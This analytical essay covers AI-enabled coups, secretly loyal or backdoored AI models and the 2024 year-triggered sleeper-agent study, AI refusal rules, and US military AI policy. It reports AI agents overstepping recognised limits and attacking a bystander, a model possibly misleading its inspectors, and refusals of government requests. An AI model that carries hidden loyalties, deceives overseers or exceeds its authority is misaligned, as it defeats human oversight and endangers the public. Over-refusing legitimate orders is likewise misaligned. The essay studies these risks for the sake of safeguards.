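An agent that never exceeds its orders is only as safe as the person who gives them. Someone who wants to seize power usually needs help from many people, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, technicians have to keep the broadcaster on air, and officials have to carry out the new government's decisions. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

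*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If machines loyal to one person replaced soldiers and officials, nobody would be left to refuse orders. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, but obedient AI in the civil service could also help a leader monitor and silence opponents. Once in power, the leader would need even fewer supporters, and strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work.

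Their report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and says that it could happen in an established democracy. A small group could also gain an advantage if it alone had access to the most capable systems.

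The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the plot. If the plot needs 50 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If machines replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

| Each person's chance of refusing | Nobody refuses out of 50 | Nobody refuses out of 5 |
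|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 95% |
| 5% | 8% | 77% |
| 20% | Under 0.01% | 33% |

It may therefore be enough for a plotter to automate the jobs that people are most likely to refuse, such as firing on a crowd, rather than the whole army.

### Secret loyalties

In the simplest version of this danger, the machines openly obey one person. If a parliament learned that the army's drones obeyed only the president, it could object before they entered service. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve the state and follow the law while working for one person or a small group.

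A secret loyalty built into one AI model would be present in every copy, whereas human spies have to be recruited individually and any of them might confess. Companies also increasingly use AI to build AI, so a model could pass its secret loyalty on to later generations. The head of an AI company might give the first instruction years before the armed forces bought a system descended from that model, and few others, if any, would need to know.

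There is no known case of a military system with a secret loyalty, but part of the mechanism has been demonstrated in language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An inspector who tested the models only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. A secretly loyal drone could likewise pass every exercise if its loyalty affected its behaviour only during a real coup.

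Inspectors could examine how developers trained a model as well as how it behaves, but they would probably need AI to get through all the material. Wijk and colleagues had this problem with the Hugging Face transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An inspector looking for secret loyalties would do better to use a model from a different developer, preferably one that shared no training data with the one being inspected.

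### Whether human refusal is a reliable safeguard

People also carry out coups. In Chile in 1973, the commanders of the armed forces overthrew an elected president, and most of their troops obeyed. Replacing soldiers with machines that took orders only through the legal chain of command would leave an ambitious general fewer troops to lead. A ruler who distrusts his officers, as some analysts believe China's leaders do, may see this as a reason to automate. But automation would protect the public less well against a ruler who breaks the law, because the soldiers it replaced might have refused to help him.

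Soldiers' refusals to obey are correlated, because soldiers watch what others do and a whole unit may share the same opinion of the government. In April 1961, when French generals seized Algiers, President de Gaulle broadcast an appeal that conscripts heard on transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating with the generals at about the same time.

This reduces the calculated gain from replacing people with machines. Suppose that in half of all plots nobody would refuse because everyone involved is loyal to the plotter, while in the other half each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody refuses is now about 50 per cent with 50 people and 80 per cent with five. Cutting the number of people from 50 to five therefore helps the plotter by about 30 percentage points, rather than about 70.

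Copies of one AI model are the extreme case of this dependence. If they all make the same decision, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they refuse, a plot has a 95 per cent chance of meeting no refusal, whether it uses five copies or 5,000. The agents at OpenAI were slightly less uniform. Some left the message board when they saw what the others were doing, but their refusal made little difference because the attack could go on without them.

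### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If copies of a model behave alike, a model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better safeguard than soldiers, because a plotter could not find a more willing copy. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems in government and the armed forces follow the law and refuse to assist a coup, and that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties.

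Human soldiers already have a similar duty. They must obey lawful orders, but the law does not excuse them for carrying out a manifestly unlawful one. Under the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. In less obvious cases, soldiers are generally expected to obey, because an army could not function if every private reviewed the legality of every order.

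A machine that reviewed every order would cause the same problem. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the machine refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. If one of those was an order to shoot down an incoming missile, mistakenly refusing it could kill people. An enemy might also learn to provoke refusals, for example by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries.

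Much of this drawback comes from having the machine judge every order. It could instead check orders against a short list of acts that a coup requires, such as using force inside the country, arresting legislators or judges, and taking over broadcasters. The machine would refuse these unless a second authority outside the chain of command, perhaps a court or a parliamentary committee, had also approved them. Such orders are rare in a foreign war, so the rule would rarely interfere with fighting. It would do little to prevent unlawful strikes abroad, which need other safeguards.

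Applying even a short list requires facts, and a plotter may control which facts the machine receives. If the president's staff falsely tell a drone that terrorists have taken the parliament, an attack on the building may look like a rescue. Soldiers outside can see who is there and talk to them, while the drone may have only the data its operators provide. Requiring a second approval also helps here, because the plotter would have to deceive or capture another institution. The rule is weakest when the institutions disagree, for example when two people claim to be president and each has a court's support. A machine should not choose between them, so the safest default is to take no action inside the country for either side.

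Some commanders may worry that a machine that can reject an order will also replace it with a plan of its own. The agents in the Hugging Face case did act on their own judgement, but they went past a limit they had recognised rather than refusing an order. A designer can allow a machine to do less than its orders require without allowing it to do more. Such a machine would stop, report the refusal to a named person and wait. Stopping can cause harm, as the missile example shows, but it doesn't let the machine choose new targets.

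Much of the same training could serve both purposes. Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. An agent with these habits would be less likely to attack a bystander to finish its task, or to obey an officer who had no right to give the order. It would also give up more often, which a commander may not want during a battle.

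The refusal rule protects nobody if one person can delete it. A head of state could order the software's supplier to remove it, or could switch to a supplier that never included it, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may resist limits set by a company. Any change to the rule would therefore need approval from more than one institution and a record that the legislature could inspect. A model with a secret loyalty could still defeat the rule by appearing to follow it until the coup began.

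For that reason, it makes sense to keep people in some of the jobs essential to a coup, even where machines would do them better. A state could require human crews to arm any drone for use inside the country, and spread those crews across several bases and commands. If a domestic operation needed 50 such people, the plotter's chances would be close to what they were before automation. But one mistaken or bribed crew member could block a lawful operation against real insurgents. The state would therefore need a quick way to replace anyone who refused, which a plotter would also try to use.

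## Limits set by suppliers, the Pentagon and the Geneva talks

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models through its contracts. The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, and diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to negotiate a treaty. These efforts mostly concern weapons and barely address whether a machine may plan a campaign, command soldiers or negotiate for a state.

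### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July the company signed a $200 million contract with the department. UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case* reports that talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform began that September and ended without agreement. By then the department was insisting on access for "all lawful uses".

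Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February. The war with Iran began two days later, while Claude was still part of Maven.

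On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion in the lawsuit that followed.

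### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define that risk differently, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) compares the definitions.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
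| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real reason to expect sabotage.

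The majority in Washington held that, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear the company would alter the model to block work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

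The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

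### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Anthropic argues that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. A developer sees failures in testing that a customer may not discover until much later. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

This argument does not extend to surveillance. Even if a model sorted millions of Americans' phone records very accurately, the objection would be to the effect on their privacy. Anthropic is free to decide what it sells, but it has no more expertise on this question than a legislator does. A developer's expertise on weapons is also limited, because it knows its model better than it knows the sensors, the enemy or the rules of engagement.

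The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask, and an analyst who has just intercepted a threat cannot wait for lawyers to discuss the terms of use. PJ Media, citing the court record, reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence.

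The Pentagon can also easily avoid one supplier's limit by using another supplier. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Anthropic's refusal would prevent a use only if every other capable supplier also refused. But private companies would then in effect be setting defence policy, and the democratic objection would be strongest.

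That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a weaker reason to forbid its contractors to use it. Such a ban costs Anthropic business with other companies and may discourage suppliers from disclosing their products' limits. The Pentagon can reply that its contractors' systems feed into its own, so a refusal by Claude in a contractor's system could also disrupt an operation.

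In June, President Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

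Barring suppliers from withdrawing a model on their own protects troops from losing a system in the middle of a battle. However, a supplier that discovered its model obeyed forged orders could warn the Pentagon but not withdraw the model itself. Protection would then have to come from the law and the department's own rules, which determine how strict "any lawful use" is.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

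The department's main rule is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The official in charge of the rewrite told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, though many people take the directive for a ban on autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the provisions below are those of 2023.

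The central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has no agreed definition. Tan reports that US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 on the ground that the right level depends on the circumstances. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of the directive, gives the standard some content through more specific demands:

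- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Its controls must show trained operators what state the system is in and how to turn functions on and off.
- Everyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

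Clear information about the system's state might have saved the F-18 that a Patriot shot down in 2003.

The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the head of research for the development decision and the head of acquisition for the fielding decision. They check, among other things, the test results, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A major change to the algorithm, the mission or the intended targets requires new approvals.

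Several kinds of weapon need no such review, including those that attack only what an operator has selected and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against incoming objects. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon.

The line between these categories can be hard to draw. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Tan describes a brigade that spots a tank formation and sends a swarm of drones after it 20 minutes later. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

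### Why the directive misses planning software

The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover the planning tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments, however much they influence a commander's choice. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, and therefore would not cover the agents of the Army's Task Force Lexington even if they began to attack enemy networks.

Calling targeting software a weapon would not necessarily make it subject to senior review. Under the directive, a weapon system can find, track, identify and prioritise targets and still count as semi-autonomous, which exempts it from that review, provided an operator makes the final selection. Those functions cover most of what Maven does before a strike.

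*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials apply the directive to drones and missiles even though the important decisions are moving into the software that commands them. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including pure software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

This would bring in a program that runs a swarm by itself but still leave out an agent that recommends a target to an officer, because that agent does not engage anything. CSIS also says its definition would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader and might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. A workable rule would have to fall between the two, perhaps covering software that names particular targets or ranks them for attack.

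### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 commits the Pentagon to becoming an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". It does not formally conflict with the directive, which sets conditions only on weapons. But an office that wants to build a planning agent is under pressure from the strategy to move quickly, and the directive does not require it to slow down.

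Other guidance does apply to such an agent. A 2021 memo lists six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, testing and monitoring in use, but it lacks the force of a department instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

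Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The staff shortage is more worrying. The division that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Weapons projects may also need the division's help, because the directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's wider responsible-AI policy.

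The Pentagon is investing more in autonomy. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A human four-star officer would lead the command.

### The Geneva conference

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, the convention's members have discussed adding a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons. Before the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible text but not on whether it should be legally binding.

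Most states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. In October, 163 had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for this, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

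Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, which makes those duties harder to fulfil. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

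The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will also recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, A News reports. Both descriptions are fair, since the states now have a mandate to produce a text but have not committed to making it binding.

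Supporters could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Governments also went outside the convention to agree the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons that the major powers did not join could still influence what companies build and what allies are willing to buy, but it would not bind the countries with the largest programmes.

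### Rules for weapons and rules for command

The table applies each instrument to three roles. The Geneva talks have not produced a final text, so their row is a forecast based on the weapons under discussion.

| Instrument | AI planning staff | AI commander | AI negotiator | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract limits | Allowed, except for mass surveillance | Barred from lethal autonomous warfare | Allowed | Anthropic, until the customer changes supplier |
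| Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Covered if it directs weapons by itself, but not if it commands soldiers | Not covered | Senior Pentagon officials, who can also waive reviews |
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Encouraged | Left to existing law and policy | Outside the Pentagon's usual work | The defence secretary |
| NSPM-11 | Must be reliable and controllable | The same, and must respect the chain of command | Possibly subject to the same standards | The president and agency heads |
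| Future Geneva instrument | Probably not covered | Covered only as part of an autonomous weapon | Not covered | States that accept it, by means still undecided |

In the column for commanders, the rules are stricter for an AI system that directs machines than for one that commands people, although commanding people is the higher grade of authority. Suppose an AI system runs a battalion and sends armed drones to attack targets it has chosen. The directive should apply, because the software and the drones can together select and engage targets without an operator. If the same system orders a company of soldiers to attack a village, no autonomous weapon is involved, because the soldiers aim and fire.

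Soldiers who see that a building is full of children can hold their fire, which a drone might not do. But soldiers at the edge of a village cannot tell whether the attack was worth making or whether the battalion should have gone around. Their commander makes those decisions, and if a machine made them instead, a court might find no superior to hold accountable under command responsibility.

Trump's memorandum comes closest to addressing this because it defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which seems to exclude machines. But the definition applies only within the memorandum, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A later president can also replace the memorandum, as Trump replaced his predecessor's.

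For an AI negotiator, the law of treaties matters far more than any of these instruments. The memorandum is also addressed to the secretary of state, so its standards of reliability and control may apply to an agent that the State Department uses in security talks, but they would not determine what the agent could offer or accept.

A rule for command would have to cover decisions rather than devices, as the pledges to keep people in control of nuclear launches do. It might require a named officer to approve any order that sends soldiers into an attack or commits reserves, while letting software issue routine instructions about fuel and repairs. The delay this causes would be a weak objection, since soldiers cannot carry out such orders at machine speed. The Geneva experts may consider "other possible measures" alongside the law on autonomous weapons, but an order from a machine to a soldier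 would fit awkwardly in a convention about weapons.
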